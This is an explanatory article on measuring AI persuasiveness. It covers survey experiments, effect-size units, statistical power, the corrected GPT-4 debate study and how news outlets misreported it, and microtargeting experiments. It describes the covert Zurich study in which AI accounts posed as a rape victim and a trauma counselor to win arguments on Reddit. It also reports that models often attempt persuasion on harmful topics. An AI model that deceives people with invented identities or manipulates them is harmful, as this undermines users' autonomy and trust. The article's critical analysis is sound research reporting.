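# How persuasive is AI? Early claims and what larger experiments found

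## How persuasion by language models is measured

Large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are AI systems that learn from very large collections of text and can then write prose and hold a conversation. They can argue for almost any position, and scholars, governments and people in the AI industry have warned that campaigns or hostile states could use them to move public opinion. Judging whether that worry is justified requires measuring how much a language model can change what people think.

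Experiments seem to disagree about whether tailoring arguments to a person makes language models more persuasive. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about the person it was trying to persuade, but that other large studies found such tailoring added little. Part of the conflict comes from how researchers measured persuasion and how many people they tested.

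### The standard experiment

Most studies of AI persuasion use some version of the same experiment. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran an unusually large one for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with 76,977 responses from UK adults, and their procedure is a good guide to the others.

Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person passed a short writing test, gave some demographic details and received one political issue at random. They rated their agreement with three statements about that issue on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained the rating in a few words. Participants were then randomly assigned to groups. Some had a live conversation of two to ten turns with a model instructed to persuade them of a set position. Others read a static message, a persuasive text of about 200 words that they could not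 reply to. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Afterwards, everyone rated the same statements again.

The persuasive effect is the difference between the average attitude of people who received the persuasive message and that of the control group, both measured after treatment. Researchers use a control group instead of just comparing each person's first and second ratings because people give slightly different answers to the same question ten minutes apart, and merely thinking about an issue can shift an opinion. Random assignment spreads these drifts evenly over both groups, so subtracting the control group's average removes them. Some bias can remain, because someone who has just spent nine minutes hearing the case for a policy can guess which answer would please the researcher, while the control group has no such hint.

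Studies differ in what the control group does. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), an experiment with static messages, the control group read nothing. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla and colleagues showed the control group a video on an unrelated subject. *DeliberationBench* (2026) had control participants chat with the same models about travel. Half of that study's twelve topics concerned how people and chatbots should interact, so talking to a chatbot could have changed opinions even without any argument.

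The result also depends on how researchers treat people who quit halfway. If people irritated by the chatbot leave early, the chatbot will look more persuasive than it is. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants after assignment, with some sign that the losses differed between conditions. When they reran the analysis assuming that no one who left had changed their views, their main findings held.

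The measured effect also depends on whom the model argues with. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the chatbot always argued against the participant's starting view. This design tends to produce larger effects than one that includes people who already agree with the model, since they can't move much further toward its position. Hackenburg and colleagues found an average effect of 9.4 points on the 0–100 scale across all participants, and 15.2 points among those who initially disagreed.

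### One result in several units

The same result can look small or large depending on the unit used to report it. In an invented experiment, 100 people in each group rate their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100. In the control group, 20 people answer 10, 30 answer 40, 30 answer 60 and 20 answer 90, so the average is 50 and half the group is above the midpoint. The treated group is identical, except that ten people who would have answered 40 answer 60 instead. Its average is only 2 points higher, but the share of people above the midpoint is 10 percentage points higher.

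The same shift in opinion can sound small or large depending on the measure. Average support might rise by only 2 points out of 100 while support on a yes/no version of the question goes from 50% to 60%. One person in ten has then changed sides, which a campaign consultant could accurately describe as converting a fifth of the opposition.

To compare results from different scales, researchers divide the shift by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely the answers spread. Here the SD is about 26, so the effect is 0.08 SD, well under the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call small. Others report an odds ratio. The odds of support are the number of supporters divided by the number of opponents. They are 50/50, or 1, in the control group and 60/40, or 1.5, in the treated group, so the odds ratio is 1.5. The number of supporters rose by a fifth, but "50% higher odds" can be misread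 as a rise of half.

The distortion can also go in the opposite direction. If every treated person instead moves up by 8 points, the average shifts four times as far, but nobody crosses the midpoint.

| Measure | Ten people move from 40 to 60 | Everyone moves up 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on the 0–100 scale | 2 points | 8 points |
| Change in share above the midpoint | 10 in 100 | 0 in 100 |
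| Standard deviations | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Odds ratio | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Papers use "percentage points", or pp, both for points on the agreement scale and for people in a hundred who change sides. These two measures can give different numbers for the same experiment. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a conversation with a chatbot moved people by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, averaged over three questions about immigrants and college costs. That is about 9 points on a 0–100 scale. When one of the three questions was recoded as yes or no, about 13 more people in a hundred supported the policy.

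In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled seven studies that compared models with human persuaders. Five of the studies used five-point scales, one used a 101-point scale, and one counted how often people taking a quiz went along with the persuader. None reported a standardized effect, so the three researchers computed Hedges' g for each, which is the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation (SD), with a correction for small samples. This puts the results in a common unit, but they still measure different outcomes, such as quiz answers and political attitudes. The size of the unit also depends on who took part, because the SD is larger when people's answers are more divided. A shift of 4 points is 0.2 SD in a group with an SD of 20, but 0.13 SD in a group with an SD of 30.

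### Ratings, attitudes and manipulation

Some evaluations ask people how persuasive a text seems instead of measuring their attitudes. This is easier, but it is a poor substitute. According to Chen and colleagues, OpenAI classed its o1 model as a medium risk for political persuasion based mainly on such ratings. They argue that these ratings rarely track real effects, so an evaluation built on them could greatly overstate or understate how persuasive a model is.

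A meta-analysis, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people judged a message and the attitudes they reported. But that correlation can arise because some readers rate any text highly and also change their minds more. It doesn't show which of two texts would persuade more people, which is usually what a developer or a campaign wants to know. The political scientist Joshua Kalla and three co-authors collected 172 political messages and asked campaign professionals and members of the public to predict which ones would work. Both groups did barely better than chance, according to AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*.

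Experiments with chatbots also show a gap between how people feel and what they do. *Sensed but Not Told* cites experiments on charitable giving in which researchers varied the chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality. Participants' trust and empathy changed, but their decisions to donate did not consistently change.

Persuasion must also be distinguished from manipulation, which is only one kind of persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and a person's autonomy. Rational persuasion works through evidence that the listener can examine and reject. The line between the two is hard to draw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* raises the question of whether all influence other than coercion and rational persuasion counts as manipulation.

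A 5-point shift on a 0–100 scale can come from true arguments or invented statistics, so researchers have to examine what the model wrote to tell which produced it. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation and rated their accuracy. Other researchers measure whether a model attempts persuasion at all, regardless of whether it changes anyone's mind. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) reports that models differ widely in this, and that they often try to persuade on harmful topics where they would refuse a direct request for help.

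### How many people an experiment needs

An experiment can miss a real effect because it tested too few people. Statisticians call the chance of detecting an effect of a given size the power of the study, and the usual target is 80%. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, gave a rule of thumb for two groups of equal size:

n ≈ 16 × SD² / d²

Here n is the number of people in each group and d is the difference the researchers hope to detect. The 16 comes from how large d must be compared with the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. By the usual standard, an estimated difference is statistically significant if it is at least about 2 standard errors from zero. For the estimate to meet that standard four times in five, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors from zero, or 2.84 in total. The standard error of a difference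 between two groups is the square root of 2 × SD² / n. Setting d equal to 2.84 standard errors and solving for n gives roughly the formula above.

The first attitude rating reduces the number of people a study needs, because most of the spread in final answers existed before the experiment began and the analysis can subtract the part that the first rating predicts. If final answers have an SD of 30 and correlate at 0.75 with the first rating, the leftover SD is about 20. The required sample quadruples each time the difference to be detected halves. With an SD of 20, detecting a 5-point difference takes 16 × 20² / 5², or 256 people per group, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 6,400 per group.

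Yes/no questions require even more participants, because they record only which side a person takes. When opinion is about evenly split, detecting a change of 5 percentage points takes 1,600 people per group, and detecting a change of 1 point takes 40,000.

Sample size matters most when an experiment compares two persuaders. One example is testing personalization, which means giving the persuader data about the individual target so that it can tailor its arguments (called microtargeting in politics). If a generic message moves people by 5 points and a personalized one by 6, 256 people per group are enough to show that the generic message works, but showing that the personalized one works better takes 6,400 per group.

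The same rule can be used to find the smallest difference that a study of a given size can reliably detect. With 150 people per group and an SD of 20, that difference is 4 × 20 / √150, or about 6.5 points. Groups of 150 are realistic for an early study. Hölbling and colleagues list 300 participants for each of two comparisons between GPT-4 and human debaters, or about 150 per group if the split was even.

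### Why small trials overstate effects

A significant result from a small trial calls for extra caution because it often exaggerates the true effect. With 150 people per group and a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is 2.3 points, so an estimate has to reach about 4.5 points to count as significant. If the true effect is 2 points, about one such trial in seven will reach significance, nearly always because chance pushed its estimate upwards. Those trials will report an average effect of 5.7 points, almost three times the true one. Because journals and newspapers prefer significant results, they can give readers an exaggerated picture even when no researcher has cheated.

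Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this factor the exaggeration ratio. At 80% power it is a harmless 1.12, but it becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%. Their main example is a published claim, based on a sample of nearly 3,000 people, that very attractive parents have more daughters: 56% of their first children were girls, against 48% for other parents. Earlier research on sex ratios suggested a true difference of at most 1pp. If it were 1pp, a statistically significant result from a sample of that size would overstate the difference eightfold on average and have a 19% chance of pointing in the wrong direction. How large a trial needs to be therefore depends on the size of the effect it is meant to detect.

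The same paper warns against planning a new study around the effect reported by an earlier small one. That effect is probably inflated, which would make the new study too small as well. A later reply, *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, doubts that the exaggeration ratio is useful for designing studies or judging single results. It accepts that selective reporting inflates effects but prefers other remedies, such as stating the smallest estimate that could have reached significance, which would be 4.5 points in the invented trial above.

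The best-known safeguard is preregistration, in which researchers publicly file their hypotheses and analysis plan before the data come in. This stops them from trying several outcomes or subgroups and presenting only the one that worked. If a study tests five independent outcomes and there is no real effect on any of them, there is a 23% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% threshold.

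Preregistration doesn't make a sample any larger. A preregistered trial with 150 people per group still needs an estimated effect of 4.5 points to reach statistical significance, and its significant results exaggerate the effect just as much as those of an unregistered trial. Preregistration also doesn't oblige anyone to publish a disappointing result, although the public plan leaves a trace of the missing trial. A complete record of trials helps with that problem. In *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed all 146 advertising experiments in an archive from US campaigns, covering more than 500,000 respondents, so selective publication could not skew the average.

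A preregistered study can also include analyses outside its plan, as long as the researchers label them. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered one estimate, across all their models, of how persuasiveness grows with model size. They also made separate estimates for the models they had trained in a uniform way and for those that companies had finished training with their own methods. These separate estimates, which the paper labels as not preregistered, deserve a little less weight.

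### Receiving a message and accepting it

Even a very large, preregistered experiment measures persuasion under unusual conditions. Participants have agreed to take part, the researchers pay them, and the message is put in front of them. This is called forced exposure, and it means the persuader doesn't have to win their attention. Exposure can be only mildly forced. Participants in the British experiments could stop after two turns and still be paid, and they continued for seven on average, but they had still signed up for a study.

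Outside a survey, a message must first get people's attention. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller set out an influential model of how opinions form, in which people must receive a message before they can accept or reject it. The shift across a population is roughly the share of people who receive the message multiplied by the average shift among them. If a conversation moves its participants by 10 points and one person in fifty has it, average opinion moves by 0.2 points.

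*Testing the RAS Model* explains that whether people receive a political message depends mostly on their political awareness. Those who follow politics closely hear far more messages, but they are also better equipped to resist them because they can recognize when an argument conflicts with their own leanings. People who pay little attention would be easier to persuade, but they seldom hear the argument. A survey experiment with forced exposure presents it to them anyway, so it may overstate real-world persuasion both by reaching more people than a campaign could and by reaching more of those who are easy to persuade.

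According to the third step of Zaller's model, people rarely hold fixed opinions on specific issues. When asked, they form an answer from whatever considerations are most prominent in their minds. A rating taken seconds after a conversation will therefore draw heavily on that conversation. This is a reason to include a recontact, a later survey of the same participants that shows how much of the effect remains.

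In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) still thought the core of his model from twenty years earlier was sound, but concluded that he had put too much emphasis on the opinions people state in surveys. He cited research in which party supporters adopted their leaders' positions but then gave those positions little weight when making political choices. A shift on a 0–100 scale could likewise have little effect on people's political choices.

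Researchers can mostly only guess how much of an effect measured in a survey would remain outside it, where campaigns spend heavily to get people's attention. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how large the effect of a persuasive video in their survey would be if it ran as a YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip. The median estimate was about 14% of the measured effect, and individual estimates ranged from 1% to 60%. At the median, a shift of 13 people in a hundred in the survey would become a shift of fewer than 2 in a hundred.

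## The GPT-4 debate experiment and the claim of superhuman persuasion

News coverage of one experiment, in which Americans debated either GPT-4 or each other, did much to spread the idea that AI can out-argue people. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) first reported it in a working paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*. The final version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* that May. Two months later, Dolan (2025) covered it for the news site PsyPost under the headline *Scientists demonstrate that "AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality"*. The experiment was serious and preregistered, but it was too small to support that headline, and in September 2026 the researchers corrected one of its main results.

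### Ten-minute debates

The researchers recruited 900 US adults through Prolific between December 2023 and April 2024. Each participant first reported their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The website then matched them with an opponent, either another participant or GPT-4, and drew a topic such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Participants rated their agreement with the proposal from 1 to 5, and the website then randomly assigned them to argue for or against it.

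The debate lasted ten minutes, with four for opening arguments, three for rebuttals and three for conclusions. Afterwards, participants rated the proposal again and guessed whether their opponent was a human or an AI.

In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's six survey answers. GPT-4 was prompted to "astutely use this information" to make its arguments more convincing to that person. Human opponents who received the answers had to read them and work out how to use them within the same time limits.

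The researchers sorted 30 topics into three groups by how strongly people had felt about them in an earlier survey. Keeping the penny in circulation was in the mildest group, and considering race in college admissions was in the strongest. The two kinds of opponent, each with or without personal data, debated topics from all three groups. This made 12 conditions of 50 debates each, or 600 debates in total. The main results combine the topic groups, which leaves 150 debates for each of the four versions of the opponent.

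Every group in the experiment took part in a debate, so there was no control group in the usual sense. The baseline group debated a human who had no personal data about them, so the results show only how much more persuasive one opponent was than another.

### Results for each opponent

Salvi and colleagues reversed the ratings where necessary so that a higher number always meant more agreement with the opponent. They then looked at the odds of ending up above any given point *a* on the five-point scale:

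odds = P(final rating > *a*) / P(final rating ≤ *a*)

Their model estimates how much each kind of opponent multiplies these odds among people who started with the same rating, and assumes that the multiplier is the same at every point on the scale. For GPT-4 with personal data, it was 1.812, which the paper reports as 81.2% higher odds. If 20 in 100 people would have ended up above some point on the scale after debating a human, the model implies that 31 in 100 would do so after debating GPT-4 with personal data. If 50 in 100 would have done so after debating a human, the figure rises to 64.

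| Comparison | Change in odds of higher agreement | 95% confidence interval | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data vs human | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | below 0.01 |
| GPT-4 without personal data vs human | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 0.30 |
| Human with personal data vs human | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4 with personal data vs GPT-4 without | +48.7% | −2.9% to +127.6% | 0.07 |

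Only the first comparison is statistically significant. GPT-4 without personal data did about as well as a human, though the confidence interval includes a substantial advantage. Humans who received personal data did slightly worse than those who didn't, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The P value in the last row was later corrected. Both the working paper and the original article gave P = 0.04 for this comparison, and the researchers concluded that personalized GPT-4 strongly outperformed the plain version. In *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues explained that this was a calculation error and that the correct value is 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The wrong figure had circulated for about two and a half years. The corrected article says that this comparison alone cannot conclusively establish an added advantage from personalization.

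The experiment is best known for the claim that personal data makes AI more persuasive, but no statistically significant result supports that claim. GPT-4's advantage over humans was significant with personal data and not without it, which doesn't show that the data made the difference. The intervals for the two versions of GPT-4 overlap from +26% to +77%, so both could have had the same true advantage.

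The corrected result leaves open whether personalization helps. The best estimate is still a sizeable gain, but the interval runs from a slight reduction in the odds to more than double. The uncertainty was so large that an estimate had to reach about +53% to count as significant, and the true gain had to be about 85% for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The researchers did not use a statistical method to choose their sample size. Much larger experiments have since found little or no gain from personalization.

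### Where 64.4% comes from

The experiment's most quoted finding is that personalized GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time, which is another way of stating the 81.2% result.

Take one person who debated personalized GPT-4 and another who debated a human, both with the same starting view. Let *p* be the chance that the first person ends up above some point on the scale, and *q* the chance that the second does. GPT-4 comes out ahead if only the first person ends up above that point, which has probability *p*(1 − *q*). The human comes out ahead if only the second person does, which has probability *q*(1 − *p*). Dividing one by the other gives the odds ratio:

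*p*(1 − *q*) / *q*(1 − *p*) = 1.812

GPT-4 is therefore ahead 1.812 times for every time the human is ahead, and its share of the pairs with a difference is

1.812 / (1.812 + 1) = 1.812 / 2.812 = 64.4%

Equally persuasive debaters would each get 50%. Applying the same formula to the ends of the confidence interval gives 55.8% (1.260 / 2.260) and 72.3% (2.607 / 3.607), so the data are compatible with anything from a small advantage to a large one. For plain GPT-4, the formula gives 54.9%, with an interval from 45.6% to 63.9%.

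The figure leaves out pairs in which the two opponents were equally persuasive, and such ties matter a good deal on a five-point scale. If 40 of every 100 pairs were ties, GPT-4 would be ahead in 39 and the human in 21, so "64% of the time" would mean 39% of all pairs. Each pair also compares two different participants in separate conversations, because no participant argued with both a human and GPT-4.

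The formula is exact when the five answers are split into two groups, but it tends to give a slightly high figure when all five are kept separate. If the people who debated humans had been spread evenly across the five answers, an odds ratio of 1.812 would put GPT-4 ahead in about 62% of unequal pairs. This correction is small compared with the width of the interval.

### "64% more persuasive"

The confusion began with a press release from the publisher, Springer Nature, which Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?* reproduces. The release opens by reporting that GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64% of the time, but further down it describes GPT-4 as "64.4% more persuasive than human opponents". Only the first claim resembles what the researchers found.

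News outlets mostly misreported the result. Gizmodo's *AI Can Beat You in a Debate* said GPT-4 was 64.4% more persuasive than humans, and added that personal data had made it "significantly more persuasive than any human". Aliyeva (2025), in *GPT-4 neural network provides more convincing answers than humans during dialogue*, reported that it was 64% more effective than real people. The headline of eWeek's *'Fascinating and Terrifying'* said AI won 64% of online arguments, although the article mentioned that the number covered only debates with clear results. The researchers only asked participants what they thought of the proposal before and after each debate, and nobody judged who won.

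On average, people who debated a human moved away from their opponent's position. There is therefore no sensible way to be 64% more persuasive than the human debaters, which would presumably mean moving people 1.64 times as far.

The Decoder's *A personalized chatbot is more likely to change your mind* mistakenly reported that GPT-4 had increased agreement by 81.7%. This was the working paper's slightly different figure for the increase in the odds of agreement.

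Gizmodo also made the mistake of reassuring readers that GPT-4 had a harder time with entrenched opinions and would do no better at changing them than readers would at Thanksgiving. For the topics people felt most strongly about, Salvi and colleagues estimated 64.2% higher odds, not much below the overall result. The estimate was not statistically significant because it came from only a third of the debates, and its interval ran from −14.7% to +216.1%. That is too few debates to conclude that GPT-4 is less persuasive on controversial topics.

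### How far opinions moved

A simpler linear analysis in the final paper makes the size of the effect easier to picture. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who debated personalized GPT-4 shifted an average of 0.36 points further towards their opponent than people who debated a human, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.60. That is about 9 points on a 0–100 scale, with an interval from 3 to 15. This difference seems too small to call superhuman. The researchers prefer the odds model because the steps between answers such as "agree" and "strongly agree" may not be equal.

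Over half of this gap came from people moving away from human opponents. According to the working paper, the average shift was −0.22 in debates between humans and +0.14 in debates with personalized GPT-4. On a 0–100 scale, these shifts equal 5.5 points away from a human opponent and 3.5 points towards GPT-4. The average shift was also negative in debates with non-personalized GPT-4 and with humans who had personal data.

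The +0.14 is uncertain. With 150 people and a reported standard deviation of 1.18, the standard error is about 0.10, so the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.05 to +0.33. Because that interval includes zero, the people who debated the most persuasive opponent in the experiment may not have changed their views on average.

GPT-4's arguments may still have been more persuasive than the raw average shows. Participants wrote out the case for their assigned side before they saw the other side's, and the researchers suspect that many of them partly persuaded themselves. If this also happened in the debates with GPT-4, its arguments had to overcome this effect before they could move anyone toward its side. A group that wrote arguments without facing an opponent would have shown how strong the effect was.

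Participants gave their second rating right after the debate, and the researchers did not recontact them later, so the experiment does not show whether changes of mind lasted.

### What the personal data changed

If GPT-4 used personal data effectively, its writing should contain some trace of this. Salvi and colleagues looked for one with software that counts types of words and scores features such as analytical language and emotional tone. GPT-4's writing differed clearly from that of humans. It relied more on logic and facts, while people wrote longer and more readable texts, told more stories and expressed more support and trust. But the researchers found hardly any difference between GPT-4 with personal data and GPT-4 without it.

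The researchers suggest that the data changed which issues GPT-4 raised, not how it wrote about them. An argument about school uniforms could stress cost to one reader and discipline to another without any change in tone or word choice, and software of this kind would miss the difference. This is possible, and they call the mechanism an open question. But they offered this explanation when they believed that personalization had a significant effect. After the correction, chance is also a reasonable explanation, and it would account for the similar texts without a hidden mechanism.

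The researchers also placed odd restrictions on GPT-4, telling it to write only one or two sentences at each stage and not to address its opponent directly unless the opponent did so first. Human debaters had no length limit. Chatbots usually give much longer answers in everyday use, so the limit may have understated what GPT-4 could do. It also left very little room for personalization, since two sentences can fit perhaps one point chosen for the reader.

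### The case for the result

The advantage over humans is better supported than the advantage from personalization. It was the largest difference in the experiment, its P value was below 0.01, and it held up in several checks.

Human debaters may have argued badly because they were assigned a side they didn't believe in. To check this, the researchers reran the analysis using only opponents who agreed with their assigned side, and personalized GPT-4 still had an advantage of +122.8%. The interval for that smaller sample is very wide, from +6.2% to +367.3%, so the result shows little beyond the direction of the difference.

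People might also respond differently to a machine. About three in four of those who debated GPT-4 realized that it was an AI, and people who thought they were facing an AI moved further towards their opponent's position. Perhaps people find it easier to concede a point to a machine than to a person, or perhaps they guessed "AI" because the arguments were good. When the researchers adjusted for these guesses, the advantage of personalized GPT-4 fell only from +81.2% to +70.2%. Since participants guessed after the debate, this adjustment can't fully separate the two explanations.

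The researchers argue more broadly that they gave GPT-4 only six facts and a simple prompt, and they expect that personality profiles, better prompts or further training would produce stronger effects. This is a fair reason not to treat their result as an upper limit. The argument is weaker as evidence about personalization, because it depends on the six facts having helped.

The researchers were also more cautious than the headlines. They called the experiment a proof of concept, not a realistic test of persuasion online, where conversations have no fixed stages and people are seldom anonymous strangers. They warned that Prolific workers differ from the general population, and they suggested testing AI against people with experience in debating or campaigning. A claim of superhuman persuasion would require at least such a test. In *This House Debates AI*, a different model, Llama 3.1 405B,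 faced 20 experienced debaters and won 51.2% of 100 debates, according to independent raters. It was competitive, but five of the humans ranked above it.

### The secret experiment on Reddit

A team at the University of Zurich tried to avoid the artificial setting by testing AI on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. They chose r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with nearly four million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, even partly, they award its writer a "delta".

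From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers used AI-run accounts to reply to 1,061 posts, an experiment described in a short draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Each post received one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the post. For personalized replies, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. The third kind came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on past comments that earned deltas. For every post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, and an AI judge picked the best in a knockout tournament.

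Personalized replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic replies 17% and those from the specially trained model 9%, compared with about 3% for human comments. The researchers claimed in the draft that their AI had surpassed all known benchmarks of human persuasiveness, and that personalized replies ranked in the 99th percentile of the forum's users. They also wrote that this persuasiveness was approaching levels that experts associate with existential risk from AI.

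The data don't support claims this strong. The researchers dropped every post that somebody later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061. If people were more likely to delete a post after a certain kind of reply, or less likely to after awarding a delta, that would distort the success rates despite random assignment.

The study also used a generous measure of success. For the human baseline, the researchers counted only direct replies to the post and credited each reply with any delta awarded in the discussion below it. That rule is reasonable, but a user may award a delta after conceding only a small point, and people who post on this forum have already said they are open to changing their minds. The comparison also set the best of 16 AI drafts against every direct human reply, including careless ones. The researchers' ranking of individual users is a better comparison because it includes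 a group of experts who had each earned at least 30 deltas. Personalized AI replies were in the 98th percentile of that group, but the accounts that posted them had an advantage over honest experts because they used deception.

The AI accounts could invent life stories. According to the forum's moderators, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Personal experience can be very persuasive, so users may have awarded some of the deltas for experiences that never happened. The experiment can't separate the effect of the arguments' quality from the effect of the lies.

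The Zurich figures on personalization are consistent with the corrected GPT-4 experiment. Personalized and generic replies differed by about one delta per hundred posts, far too little to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it had run, and the moderators made it public in April 2025. The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's ban on undisclosed AI comments, but argued that the question was important enough to justify doing so and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. They said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen.

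The university first defended publication, arguing in a reply quoted by the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to their value. The principal investigator received a formal warning, and Retraction Watch later reported that the team had not followed recommendations from the university's ethics committee. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. The university then told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the researchers apologized again and permanently stopped using the data. The draft was never published as a peer-reviewed article, and its public link stopped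 working within days, but it survives because Retraction Watch had downloaded a copy.

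## Larger tests of personalized messages

The GPT-4 debate experiment left open whether personal data makes a language model more persuasive. Political campaigns were using personal data to target voters years before GPT-4. The consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data from 50 million voters to target advertisements in the 2016 US presidential election, and its chief executive boasted that it could sway people by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) write that the firm most likely exaggerated. But they worried that language models would make the method much cheaper, since nobody would have to write a separate advertisement for each kind of person.

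### Early evidence for tailored messages

Simchon and his co-authors studied openness, a measure of how much people enjoy new experiences. They chose ten real political ads from Facebook and used a language model to score how well each would suit open people. In two studies, 440 and 804 people in the UK rated how persuasive the ads seemed, from 1 to 5, then filled in a personality questionnaire. Ratings fell by 0.07 to 0.08 points for each standard deviation of mismatch between the person and the ad.

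In two more studies with about 800 people each, AI rewrote the ads for people with high or low openness. The effect of mismatch was smaller, at 0.03 points for ChatGPT's versions and a statistically insignificant 0.01 points for the older GPT-3's.

The researchers argued that small effects matter at scale. In their simulation, replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would persuade another 2,490 people out of every 100,000. But the simulation counted people as persuaded if they rated an ad above the midpoint for persuasiveness. The researchers did not measure whether the ads changed opinions on the issues. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, the same team (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) later found that pop-up warnings did not remove the advantage of matched ads.

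Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, reported seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total. GPT-3 and ChatGPT wrote product ads, for items such as iPhones and sneakers, and appeals for climate action, all tailored to particular personality traits or moral values. Participants mostly rated how persuasive the messages were, and in some studies also said how much they would pay or donate. Of the 33 effects tested, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

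Their last study was the most realistic. ChatGPT wrote an ad for a weekend in Rome for each of 297 people, based on their most prominent personality trait in a questionnaire completed months before. People who saw their personalized ad first were willing to pay $117 more for the trip than people who first saw a generic ad, although the confidence interval almost reached zero. Personalized sneaker ads made no significant difference.

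Apart from that study, which included a generic ad, both papers mainly compared messages that fit the reader with messages that fit someone else. But a campaign deciding whether to buy personal data needs to know whether a tailored message beats the best message it could send to everyone.

### GPT-4 with live personal data

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) made that comparison and measured opinions directly in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. Their preregistered experiment had 8,587 participants in the United States. Each person first reported ten attributes: age, ethnicity, gender, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and political engagement. The researchers' website then inserted some of these answers into a prompt, and GPT-4 wrote an argument of about 200 words for that person. The prompt told GPT-4 to choose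 its arguments, tone and style to suit the reader, but not to mention the data or reveal that it was an AI.

About 64% of participants received a message based on one, three, five, seven or nine of their real attributes. Another 16% received a generic message that GPT-4 wrote without any data about them. A further 10% received a message that GPT-4 tailored to attributes they did not have, and the remaining 10%, the control group, read nothing. Each message argued for one of four positions, which concerned sanctions on China, support for NATO, renewable energy and digital privacy. Everyone then answered five questions about the issue.

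The table shows the persuasive effects in percentage points of average support for the position.

| Issue | Generic message | Correctly tailored | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| China sanctions | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| NATO support | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

GPT-4 was persuasive on every issue except renewable energy, which most participants already supported strongly. But its tailored messages did 1.4 points worse on average than its generic ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.226). That P value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 3.6 points worse to 0.9 points better, so an average gain of much more than one point is unlikely, at least for these issues and this prompt.

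Using more data about each person didn't help either. Each additional attribute added an estimated 0.13 points (P = 0.20), and messages based on nine attributes did no better than messages based on one. No attribute was more useful than the others. Tailored messages persuaded people aged 46 or older more than younger people, but this could easily be chance because it was the only significant result among six such comparisons. The other five were by gender, education, party, political engagement and religion.

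The results for wrongly tailored messages suggest how earlier studies could have found a benefit from matching. On NATO, the generic message was the most persuasive, but correctly tailored messages still beat wrongly tailored ones by 4.7 points. Across all four issues, wrongly tailored messages were only half as persuasive as generic ones. Researchers who compare only matched and mismatched messages can therefore mistake the harm from mismatching for a benefit from personalization.

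### Tailoring and conversation

A static message gives a persuader only one chance to use personal data, so in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also tested conversations. They ran two preregistered experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on politics in school classrooms with 1,819. Some participants started out neutral, and GPT-4 argued against the starting view of everyone else.

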